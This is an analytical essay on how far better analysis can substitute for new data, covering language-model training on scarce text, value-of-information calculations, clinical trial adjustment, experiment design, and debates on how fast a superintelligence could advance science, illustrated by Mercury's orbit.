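After 256 epochs, q0 matched a model trained on about 12 times as much text with nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. After 960 epochs, the multiple was 12.9, an increase of about 8% for 3.75 times as many epochs.

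The appendices of the paper allow a rough estimate of what a multiple of ten costs in computation:

- **Ordinary training.** The nanochat models needed about a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.05. A model card on Hugging Face gives 561 million parameters for the middle of the three sizes used. One pass over the text then takes 6 × 561 million × 1 billion, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- **q0.** It reached the same loss after about 56 epochs, or 5.6 billion tokens. Each token passes through ten of the model's 30 layers five times, which roughly doubles the cost of a token, and running the teacher adds about a quarter. The total is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

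Using a tenth of the text therefore took about 45 times the computation. The same method gives estimates for the longer runs:

| Epochs | Text saved | Computation, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 10 times | about 45 times |
| 256 | 12 times | about 180 times |
| 960 | 12.9 times | about 630 times |

The main uncertainty is which size of nanochat did best at each amount of text. The design rule in Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues' *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (2026) gives the smallest about 186 million parameters and the largest about 1.1 billion, so the true ratios could be half or three times those given here. If computation keeps growing fourfold a year, a 45-fold increase takes less than three years, so the first tenfold reduction in text is feasible. Increasing computation from 45-fold to 630-fold raised that reduction by less than a third.

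These figures cover only training. The full ensemble runs up to 128 copies of the model for every token, although 16 copies did almost as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model, but did not try it.

### Why the multiples cannot be compared

The multiple of 12.9 for q0 can't be compared directly with the 5.17 projected for the ensembles of Kim and colleagues, because the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues used a baseline that could repeat its text and had the best model size and number of epochs they could find. The nanochat baseline used for q0 is much weaker at small amounts of text, with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens. Mandal and colleagues' own model, trained in the normal way, reached 3.80 after one epoch and 3.37 after four. Matching those losses on the nanochat curve takes 2.3 and 4.0 times as much text, so normal training gave a multiple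 of four without any ensemble or distillation. An ensemble of eight independently trained models reached 10, and the new techniques raised that to 12 for the same number of epochs.

The same reduction in loss can also correspond to very different amounts of extra text at different points on a baseline curve. On the nanochat curve, reducing the loss by 0.01 is equivalent to adding about 1 million tokens near 100 million tokens, but about 46 million near 1 billion.

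A badly tuned baseline can make a method look better than it is. Some researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, need less text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with the usual weight decay, getting losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, and most of the apparent advantage was gone. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the small remaining difference does not show which is better.)

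The largest multiple that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5, has a similar weakness. They took a model already trained on a great deal of text and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models scored higher than a model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion. But the ordinary run used settings from earlier work. On 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model) raised average accuracy from 30.6% to 34.5% before they repeated any text or used an ensemble. A better-tuned run on the 73 billion tokens might have scored higher too.

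Multiplying the gains from separate papers gives a misleading total, because two methods may exploit the same unused information. If they do, adding the second method to the first helps little.

### Rewriting the text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each document, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and train on both versions. The new wording gives the learner another chance to absorb the content without memorising the original sentences. Roberts and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to cover this:

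L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E(R) + P × (1 − R)ˢ × (extra epochs)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. E(R) replaces the fixed floor because rewrites change how closely the training text resembles the test text. The last term penalises repetition. The extra epochs are the passes over the natural text after the first, and P and s are constants fitted to the data.

They also count the computation spent on rewriting, which earlier scaling laws for synthetic text had treated as free:

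total computation = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

For each rewritten token, a rewriting model with Nᵣ parameters uses about 2Nᵣ operations to read the original and another 2Nᵣ to write the new version. If the rewriter is the same size as the model being trained, with N parameters, making and learning from a rewritten token takes 10N operations, compared with 6N for a natural one. Rewriting has to improve learning enough to justify the extra computation.

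The main test with scarce text used 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model size, a rewriter of that size first trained on the same pages. It then learned to follow rewriting instructions from only 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, which limited how much outside knowledge could enter. Models trained only on the original pages began to overfit after three epochs, and models that also trained on rewrites outperformed them at every size.

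The best share of rewrites increased with computation. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 13% with enough computation for three epochs to 71% with enough for 24. In the larger run, about 80% of the computation went to generating rewrites and training on them, which left enough for fewer than five passes over the natural text. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but natural text alone was better for answering questions until the budget exceeded six epochs.

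The accounting excludes the compute used to train the rewriter, roughly one extra epoch. The gains were also smaller on another collection of web text, so the best share of 71% may not apply to other datasets.

Larger models can still benefit from rewritten text when text is plentiful and an outside model does the rewriting. Qin and colleagues had projected from small models that paraphrased text would stop helping above about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 32% rewrites, and it clearly outperformed one trained on natural text with the same amount of computation. It also predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 test collections, using about a tenth of the computation used to train the rewriter, which shows that a model can surpass the rewriter it learns from.

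Using a separately trained model to rewrite the training text makes a data-efficiency multiple harder to interpret, because the rewrites can contain knowledge from that model's own training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters write 32 new versions of every document in a collection of 200 million tokens. This helped a small model that already used strong weight decay as much as having 1.48 times as much text would have. When they instead had the generator write reasoning that linked each part of a document to the next, and inserted it into the original, the multiple rose to 1.80. They expect the gains to hold for a generator trained only on the same text, but could not test this because a generator trained on so little text would be too weak.

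In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models to rewrite text, targeting whatever the model being trained had not yet learned. They report that the rewritten text had 3.4 to 5.2 times the value of repeating the original, judged by accuracy on test questions. They rewarded the rewriting models for staying faithful to the source, but these models, too, had started from a model trained on outside text.

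### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text can also make a model worse. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 10,000. If a model writes 10,000 sentences at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. The phrase will then be missing from the training data of a new model that learns only from those sentences, and of any later model that learns only from the new model's output. Over many rounds, rare expressions and facts disappear and the text becomes more uniform, a process called *model collapse*.

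Keeping the original text in the training mixture prevents the loss, because the rare phrase then appears in every round. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a student trained on both real and generated text outperformed its teacher, which was the same size. The longest test is q0, in which each run at the 256-epoch setting had a chain of 56 copies, each learning from the one before. At every step, 55% of the training signal came from the real text and 45% from the previous copy. The ensemble was better with this chain than without it, but in very long runs the copies eventually got worse despite the real text.

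Rewriting offers further protection if each new document must follow a real one. Yu and Xiong found that their rewritten text kept the variety of the original collection. Real text still has some value that rewrites lack. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment with scarce text, the largest model did better on general web text when rewrites made up 71% of its training text than when they made up all of it, even at the highest budget.

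### How much text people need

Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that the most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A range of 10 to 100 trillion would be 50,000 to 500,000 times what a person takes in. He concludes that people must learn in a fundamentally different way, since even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten.

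The ratio does not measure how much more efficiently people learn from data, because people and models do not end up at the same level. No person knows as much law, medicine and programming, in as many languages, as a leading model does, and the model needs some of the extra text to gain that breadth. A fairer comparison gives a model about as much text as a person gets. Trained on 100 million tokens, the best version of q0 answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25%. An adult who had read and heard that much would probably do far better. People therefore do learn more efficiently from data, but how much more efficiently is uncertain.

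Patel considers the objection that evolution gives people a head start. He replies that the human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold a trained network, since leading models take up terabytes. The genome is actually only about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries two bits, and this strengthens his argument. But a prior can be useful without being large. The laboratory's knowledge of its batch could be stated in two numbers and was as informative as 25 readings. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, which would easily fit in a gigabyte. So evolution may explain much of the gap without having stored any language in the genome.

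Attempts to give language models a comparable head start have had little success so far. Stern and colleagues trained models on artificial patterns, such as nested brackets and evolving grids of cells, before training them on human text. With total computation held equal, this never worked better than training only on human text, even when text-only training meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models lost what they had learned from the patterns once they were trained on language. When the pattern training was added as extra computation, it helped with 50 and 100 million tokens of text, about as much as people may learn language from, but not with a billion.

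People also learn through their senses. Patel estimates that counting sensory experience would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which reduces the ratio to between 100 and 10,000 at the extremes of his ranges. He answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that the senses together contribute little, because someone who cannot see still learns about objects by touching and moving them. Acting on things also provides a kind of evidence that reading does not, as when a child drops a cup and sees what happens.

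## Choosing between another experiment and more analysis

A child who drops a cup gets an answer at once and almost for free. A drug company may pay millions of dollars and wait years for an answer, so it has to decide whether its next experiment is worth more than further analysis of the data it has. The doubling test shows which input is scarcer but ignores prices. To decide what to pay for next, a decision-maker can work out for each possible step

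reduction in expected loss ÷ (price + cost of delay)

and take the step with the highest ratio, provided it is above 1. The loss is the gap between the payoff of the option the decision-maker chooses and the payoff of the option that would have turned out best.

Suppose a company can run an experiment or reanalyse old data, and each month of delay costs it $200,000:

| Step | Reduction in expected loss | Price | Time | Ratio, ignoring delay | Ratio, counting delay |
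|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | $3 million | $500,000 | 6 months | 6.0 | 1.76 |
| Reanalysis | $900,000 | $200,000 | 1 month | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The experiment looks better than the reanalysis only if the company ignores the delay. After the reanalysis, the company should recalculate the experiment's value, because the two steps may remove some of the same uncertainty. If the experiment would now reduce the expected loss by only $2.1 million, it is still worth its full cost of $1.7 million.

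The ratio is for ordering steps the company can take one after another. If it could take only one, it should compare net gains, which are $1.3 million for the experiment and $500,000 for the reanalysis. The rule also accounts for only the next step, so it can miss steps that are valuable only together, as pilots and planes are in Amodei's example.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from making an observation before deciding. In symbols,

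value of information = E[max E(U | a, x)] − max E(U | a)

where a is an option, x is a possible result of the observation, U is the payoff, and E is an expected value. Each maximum is over the options. The first term is the expected payoff of seeing the result and then choosing, and the second is the expected payoff of choosing now.

Suppose a health service has to decide whether to adopt a new treatment. There is a 40% chance that the treatment works, in which case adopting it gains $10 million, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case adopting it loses $5 million. Rejecting it gains nothing. The expected payoff of adopting it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = $1 million, so without more evidence the service should adopt it.

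A study could first test the treatment and give the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the treatment works:

- A favourable result has a probability of 42%. The service would adopt, which contributes 0.36 × 10 − 0.06 × 5 = $3.3 million to the expected payoff.
- An unfavourable result has a probability of 58%. Adopting would contribute 0.04 × 10 − 0.54 × 5 = −$2.3 million, so the service would reject the treatment and get nothing.

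The study raises the expected payoff from $1 million to $3.3 million, so it is worth up to $2.3 million. A study that was always right would be worth $3 million.

Now suppose that adopting a treatment that doesn't work loses only $500,000. The expected payoff of adopting without a study is $3.7 million. Even after an unfavourable result, adopting would contribute 0.04 × $10 million − 0.54 × $500,000 = $130,000 to the expected payoff. The service should therefore adopt whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing, although it is as accurate as before. If it were right 95% of the time, an unfavourable result would change the decision, and the study would be worth $85,000.

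Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, recommend this kind of calculation to health services and research funders. They distinguish the value of perfect information, which is the most that any research could be worth, from the value of a particular study, which depends on its design and sample size. They calculate the study's net benefit as its value minus its cost, which includes losses to participants who do not benefit from taking part. They report that such calculations have had limited influence on real decisions, partly because people see them as complex, hard to interpret and slow to compute.

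The formula also covers analysis. A reasoner that has not yet analysed its data does not know what the result will be, so it can treat that result as x. The value of analysis is always zero for an ideal reasoner, because such a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its data.

Waiting for a study also delays any benefit from the treatment. Suppose, in the original example, that the treatment's gains or losses arrive evenly over ten years and the 90% study takes one year. If the service waits, it gets nine-tenths of $3.3 million, or $2.97 million. If it adopts the treatment at once and drops it after an unfavourable result, it also gets a tenth of $1 million for the first year, for a total of $3.07 million. But if dropping the treatment costs $500,000, perhaps because the service has bought equipment for it, the 58% chance of having to do so costs $290,000 on average, and waiting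 is better. For such cases, Fenwick and colleagues describe a compromise in which the service pays for the treatment only for patients in the research. Other patients may then miss the best treatment until the results arrive.

### Analysis in place of patients

Outcomes in a clinical trial vary partly because the patients differed before treatment began. If researchers can predict some of this variation, they can subtract it. Where R is the correlation between the prediction and the outcome,

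variance after adjustment = (1 − R²) × variance before adjustment

In a trial with 1,000 patients, adjusting for a predictor that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome removes 25% of the variance. Without the adjustment, the trial would need 1,000/0.75 = 1,333 patients to be equally precise. The analysis therefore avoids recruiting 333 extra patients, who would cost $3.3 million at an assumed $10,000 each. The researchers could instead recruit 750 patients and get the same precision as 1,000 without the adjustment, which would save $2.5 million.

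| Correlation with the outcome | Variance removed | Equivalent extra patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 333 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 961 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 4,263 |

Internet companies use the same idea when they show two versions of a page to random groups of users. Deng, Xu and colleagues introduced CUPED, a method that adjusts the results using data from before the experiment, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*. A user who searched a lot last month will probably search a lot this month whichever version appears. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, CUPED cut the variance by about half, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between the data from before and during the experiment. An experiment therefore needed half as many users or half the time. Microsoft calls CUPED an industry-standard technique.

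The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted a similar method for clinical trials. Its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) describes how researchers train a model on data from earlier patients to predict how each new patient would do on a placebo. They use the expected accuracy of the predictions to plan the size of the trial, and adjust for the predictions when they analyse the results. The opinion covers trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a score on a memory test.

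A bad model wastes this opportunity but does little other harm. The predictions use only information from before the trial randomly assigns treatments, so in a large enough trial they don't bias the estimated effect or produce extra false positives. The EMA still declined to endorse a general procedure for building the models or to say how accurate they would be across different diseases. It warned that a model may fail when the usual treatment for a disease changes, and that planners who are too optimistic about its accuracy will recruit too few patients.

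The method's developer tested it on a completed trial in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease, using models trained on data from 6,919 other people. The better model's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes. After lowering this to 0.39 as a precaution, the developer calculated that 343 patients would have been enough, 15% fewer than the trial used. With a simpler model, the reduction was 10%.

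These savings are relative to an analysis with no adjustment, which is a weak baseline. In one of the developer's simulations, where outcomes depended linearly on patients' starting measurements, ordinary adjustment for a starting measurement did as well as adding the model's prediction. In another, where the earlier patients differed from those in the trial, the predictions reduced the average squared error by only 11%, compared with 76% in a similar simulation without that mismatch.

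Drug companies have been slow to use such models. European regulators have seen few submissions that combine several measurements into one predictive score, and not many that use machine learning, according to EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry.

A superintelligent system could build better predictors, but only from what can be known before treatment begins. If the available measurements can explain at most half the variance in outcomes, even perfect analysis can only halve the number of patients needed. A tenfold reduction would require a correlation of about 0.95 between predicted and actual outcomes.

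### Predictions in place of measurements

Predictions can also stand in for expensive measurements. A model can judge from satellite images whether a patch of forest has lost its trees, while a reliable answer may take a visit. Treating the model's output as fact is risky, because its errors may all lean the same way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct for this with a small set of real measurements:

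estimate = average prediction for the unmeasured cases − average error of the predictions on the measured cases

Suppose the model predicts that 30% of 100,000 patches have lost their trees. Field workers visit 400 random patches and find that the model's figure for those patches is 5 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 25%.

When there are many unmeasured cases, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. If their standard deviation is half that of the measurements, the method needs a quarter as many measurements as an estimate that ignores the model. If it is 1.2 times as large, the method needs 44% more. *PPI++* (2023) removes this risk by giving the predictions less weight when they are poor. With the best weight and many unmeasured cases, the predictions remove a share of the variance equal to R², as in a clinical trial.

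Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on six real datasets. For each, they counted the measurements needed to establish a particular finding, such as that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms:

| Subject | With predictions | Measurements alone | Data-efficiency multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 | 2.5 |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 | 2.4 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 | 1.7 |
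| Income | 177 | 282 | 1.6 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 1.2 |
| Gene activity in yeast | 764 | 900 | 1.2 |

Treating the predictions as real measurements produced narrow confidence intervals that missed the true value. With the proteins, it greatly overstated the association the researchers were studying. The few hundred real measurements were therefore essential, even with a structure predictor as good as DeepMind's AlphaFold. In its basic form, the correction also requires the measured cases to be a random sample of the population being studied. Measuring only the accessible parts of a forest could bias the estimate.

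### Choosing the most informative experiment

Better analysis can also reduce the number of experiments needed by helping researchers choose more informative ones. Suppose a type of metal part breaks above some load between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and engineers want to find that threshold to within a kilogram. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, each result halves it, and ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If they pick loads at random, then after n tests the nearest tested load on either side of the threshold is on average about 1,000/n kilograms away, so they need roughly 1,000 tests.

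The saving is this large because each result gives information about every other load. A part that breaks at 500 kilograms would also have broken at 600. By contrast, if exactly one of 1,000 chemicals speeds up a reaction and all are equally likely to be the one, a chemist who tests them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average, whatever the order. To do better, the chemist would have to test mixtures or have a theory about which chemicals are more promising.

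Ross King and colleagues built a robot that both chose and carried out experiments. It grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene to work out which enzyme that gene was responsible for. A strain that lacks an enzyme may grow only if it receives a nutrient it can no longer make. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a test with eight genes and nine nutrients, which the robot could supply singly or in pairs, giving 360 possible experiments. The robot could run one experiment on each of four genes every 48 hours, so trying them all would have taken more than 180 days. The researchers allowed it five rounds, or ten days.

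After each round, the robot discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted, then chose the next experiment to minimise the expected cost of reaching the answer. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The robot's choices were competitive with people's. According to the science-news site Hayadan, these cost ratios are for reaching 70% accuracy, and the robot needed half as many experiments as the cheapest-first strategy. The site gives accuracies of 79.5% for the robot, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice.

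The hundredfold saving was in money, and the reduction in the number of experiments was probably much smaller. The most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, so a strategy could save a great deal just by avoiding it. The robot also began with a detailed model of how yeast makes these amino acids, and its task was to rediscover known facts. For five of the eight genes, more than one enzyme remained possible at the end, because only nine of the 22 chemicals in the pathway were available and no strategy could have narrowed the options further with those nine.

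King's later robot, Adam, chose from thousands of combinations of yeast strains and growing conditions. According to the OECD, it started over 100 experiments a day, each lasting many days. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, King's interviewer calls Adam the first robot scientist to generate new scientific knowledge. Such automation lets a laboratory test more hypotheses at once.

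### Better tests or more tests

Drug companies test large numbers of compounds on cells or animals before they try a few on people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why this has become less productive. The number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and other tools improved enormously. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

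Their explanation centres on *predictive validity*, the correlation between how compounds perform in a laboratory test and how they perform in people. To see why it matters so much, suppose both kinds of performance follow a bell curve, and a company tests 1,000 compounds and picks the one with the best laboratory score. That score will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the predictive validity is 0.5, the compound's performance in people will be, on average, only 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations above the mean.

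| Compounds tested | Validity 0.1 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.44 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many compounds. With a validity of 0.1, even testing a hundred times as many helps very little. Scannell and Bosley used a fuller model, which calculates how often a compound that passes the laboratory test would also succeed in people. They too found that, over much of the range they examined, raising validity by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many compounds.

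Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one model of drug screening, a single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 screened. Two tests in a row with validities of 0.7 find one for every 33, and three with validities of 0.6 find one for every 70. The single test also passes a smaller share of bad compounds. A second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in people, so a laboratory model may be a bad guide to patients even if it agrees with other laboratory models.

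The paper suggests that research productivity fell because models that predict human outcomes well lead to effective drugs, after which those models are no longer needed and research moves on to diseases that have only poor models. This hypothesis fits the history, but the calculations do not test it.

Nobody can measure predictive validity precisely for a new disease, because few compounds reach people. Scannell and Bosley propose checking laboratory models against diseases that already have approved drugs. Much of this work would be analysis of existing results, and it could improve every later choice of experiment. But for an untreated disease, only trials in people can show whether a model works. An AI system that could recognise or design better laboratory models might greatly reduce the number of failed trials, while one that only screened compounds faster would do little about predictive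 validity.

### Experiments that have to run in sequence

The engineers looking for the breaking load need only ten tests if they wait for each result before choosing the next load. If they have enough equipment, they can test several loads at once and finish sooner, but they will need more tests in total. Suppose each test costs $1,000, and each round takes a day and costs $10,000 in delay:

| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Total cost |
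|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | $110,000 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | $57,000 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | $82,000 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | $1,009,000 |

Nine tests in each round divide the remaining range into ten parts, so three rounds reduce it a thousandfold. This is the cheapest of the four plans at these prices, though it uses nearly three times as many tests as the first. If delay cost nothing, testing one load at a time would be cheapest.

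Some experiments have to run in sequence. A plant breeder who wants to cross the offspring of an earlier cross has to wait for the first plants to mature. If a generation takes four months, five generations take 20 months, however many fields the breeder has. Doctors need to know which doses of a drug are safe before they can give it to thousands of people. By contrast, the causal experiments that Eberhardt and colleagues describe can all run at once.

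Better analysis can make some steps in a sequence unnecessary. A breeder who could predict a plant's traits from its genes could choose the parents of the next generation without growing every candidate to maturity, but would still have to wait for those parents to flower.

### Faster substitute outcomes

Researchers can also shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. They may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, or tumour size instead of how long patients live. Medical researchers call such a measure a *surrogate endpoint*.

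A quick substitute can be worth more than a slower and more accurate measurement. Take the health service's original decision, in which the treatment has a 40% chance of gaining $10 million over ten years and a 60% chance of losing $5 million. Suppose that a study of patients' survival is right 95% of the time but takes five years, while a study of a blood marker is right 75% of the time and takes one. Ignoring the cost of the studies and of changing course, the expected payoffs are:

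| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no study | $1.00 million |
| Wait five years for the survival study | $1.83 million |
| Wait one year for the marker study | $2.03 million |
| Follow the marker study after one year and the survival study after five | $2.73 million |

The last plan is best because the marker guides the decision for four years, and the survival study can then correct it.

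The marker may not reliably predict how this treatment affects patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. A treatment can improve a marker and still harm patients in some other way. If lowering a marker prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients while a side effect causes 30, the treatment causes ten more deaths than it prevents, but it will look like a success in a trial that measures only the marker.

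A larger trial of the marker would not reveal the error, because the marker would look the same with or without the side effect. If the marker were right only half the time for this treatment, following it for the full ten years would reduce the health service's expected payoff to $450,000, less than half what it would get by adopting the treatment without a study.

To find out how far to trust a marker, researchers need trials that recorded both the marker and the final outcome, preferably for several treatments that work in different ways. Where such trials exist, better analysis could identify more reliable markers and estimate how often each one is misleading. But a treatment that works in a new way may have side effects that earlier treatments did not, so researchers would still have to follow some patients until the final outcome.

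## How far science could advance with few new experiments

A drug company that has to follow patients for years cannot avoid the wait by analysing existing data. In other cases, scientists had the decisive data for decades before anyone understood them. Writers on superintelligence cite both kinds of example and disagree about which is more typical of future discoveries.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. They accept that it would sometimes have to wait for results. But besides finding answers in old data and devising quicker tests, it could use several other shortcuts that If Anyone Builds It describes:

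- It could run many tests at once and untangle the mixed results afterwards, which makes sense when thinking costs less than testing.
- It could build equipment that experiments faster. Instead of ordering a series of drugs from a laboratory, for example, it could order one bacterium that carries the genetic instructions for all of them.
- It could list its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true, with no test at all.

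The last shortcut fails if the truth is not on the list. It fails 5% of the time if the ten guesses have a combined probability of 95%, but 60% of the time if their combined probability is only 40%, which is likely when the reasoner knows little about the subject.

According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* (If Anyone Builds It), machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a superintelligence would have the equivalent of 27 years to think while a cell culture grew for one day, so it would have a strong incentive to look for shortcuts. But once it had extracted everything its data contained about the cells, it could learn nothing more about them by thinking longer.

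Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His 2008 essay *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, responds to a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a microscopic factory. Kelly thinks a machine smarter than people may well exist by 2045 and expects it to speed up science, but he says "not much" will happen the day after it appears.

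His main reason is that the facts needed to cure cancer or stop ageing are not in the literature. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their own pace. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version of the essay, Kelly adds that research takes persistence and experience as well as intelligence.

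These points are strong reasons to doubt that discovery could be instant. They do not establish how many experiments a much better reasoner would need, and even if it made little progress on the first day, it could make enormous progress over the following five years.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) argues that extra intelligence would add a good deal but would not bring instant transformation. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can direct laboratory equipment. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence adds, as economists ask how much one more worker adds. This marginal return falls when something else runs short, such as data, time for experiments to finish, or permission to run them. Over longer periods, intelligence can relieve some of these shortages,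 for instance by inventing a cell test to replace an animal test.

He predicts that such systems would achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years' worth in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in one year. Making 1,000 years' worth of progress in ten years is the same average rate as making 100 years' worth in one, so his objection is to the short deadline. If a chain of experiments takes three years no matter how many laboratories take part, nothing that depends on the final result can arrive in the first year.

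*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to Amodei, questions whether anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks he describes cannot be sped up or avoided, given that AI would apply many times more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has spent on any topic. Amodei expects intelligence to get around most of them eventually, so the disagreement is mainly about how long that would take.

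The three positions differ over how much of the necessary information people already have. None holds that thought can supply every missing fact, or that better thinking is useless. Past discoveries give some evidence on this disagreement, because historians know what data were available and what scientists still had to observe.

### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the sun. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used observations reaching back more than a century to show that the pull of the other planets did not fully explain this movement. By 1882 astronomers put the unexplained part at 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). At that rate the perihelion would take about 3 million years to circle the sun.

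Le Verrier suspected that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit. He had good grounds, having used similar reasoning about irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 within a degree of the place he gave. Astronomers searched for the new planet for decades, including during eclipses, but it was not there. An extra planet fitted the orbital data well, and only looking at the sky could rule it out.

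Einstein explained the discrepancy in November 1915 without any new observation. In general relativity, the perihelion advances on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives a total of 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein could not adjust any of them to fit.

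Existing data also helped to eliminate rival theories:

| Theory | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, per century |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | 0″ |
| Einstein's unfinished theory of 1913 | 18″ |
| Newton's law with gravity falling as 1/r²·⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹⁶ | 43″ |
| General relativity | 43″ |

The American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested the third theory in 1894, choosing the exponent to fit Mercury. The same change would make the closest point of the moon's orbit advance by about 140 extra arcseconds per century. By 1903, calculations of the moon's motion were accurate enough to exclude this, so someone could have rejected Hall's theory without making new observations.

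If Anyone Builds It argues that general relativity was clearly correct before astronomers first tested it on new data by photographing starlight during the eclipse of May 1919. On this view, scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect themselves from hindsight and cheating, and a better reasoner would not need that rule. This is largely right about Einstein's theory, which had no constant to adjust. But old data become weaker evidence when theorists try many ideas against them. If each of 50 false theories has a 2% chance of matching a known result by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will match. A careful reasoner would need to allow for the number of theories it had tried, unless it committed to a prediction before a new observation.

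Einstein's finished theory was tested after three and a half years, not the eight stated on the page. The eight years are counted from 1911, when he first predicted, from an incomplete theory, how far the sun would bend starlight. A German expedition set out to photograph the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russian authorities interned its members. Good photographs would have counted against the theory Einstein held at the time, because it predicted only half the bending that the finished theory did.

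Some of the quicker tests that *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, such as comparing clocks on satellites, require technology that nobody had in 1915. But satellites illustrate how engineers can prepare for more than one theory. According to general and special relativity together, a clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day relative to a clock on the ground, enough time for light to travel 11 kilometres. For a test satellite launched in 1977, engineers built a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks, measured a gain within 1% of the prediction, and then switched it on. The precaution took little effort because the engineers had only two possibilities to prepare for and knew both in advance.

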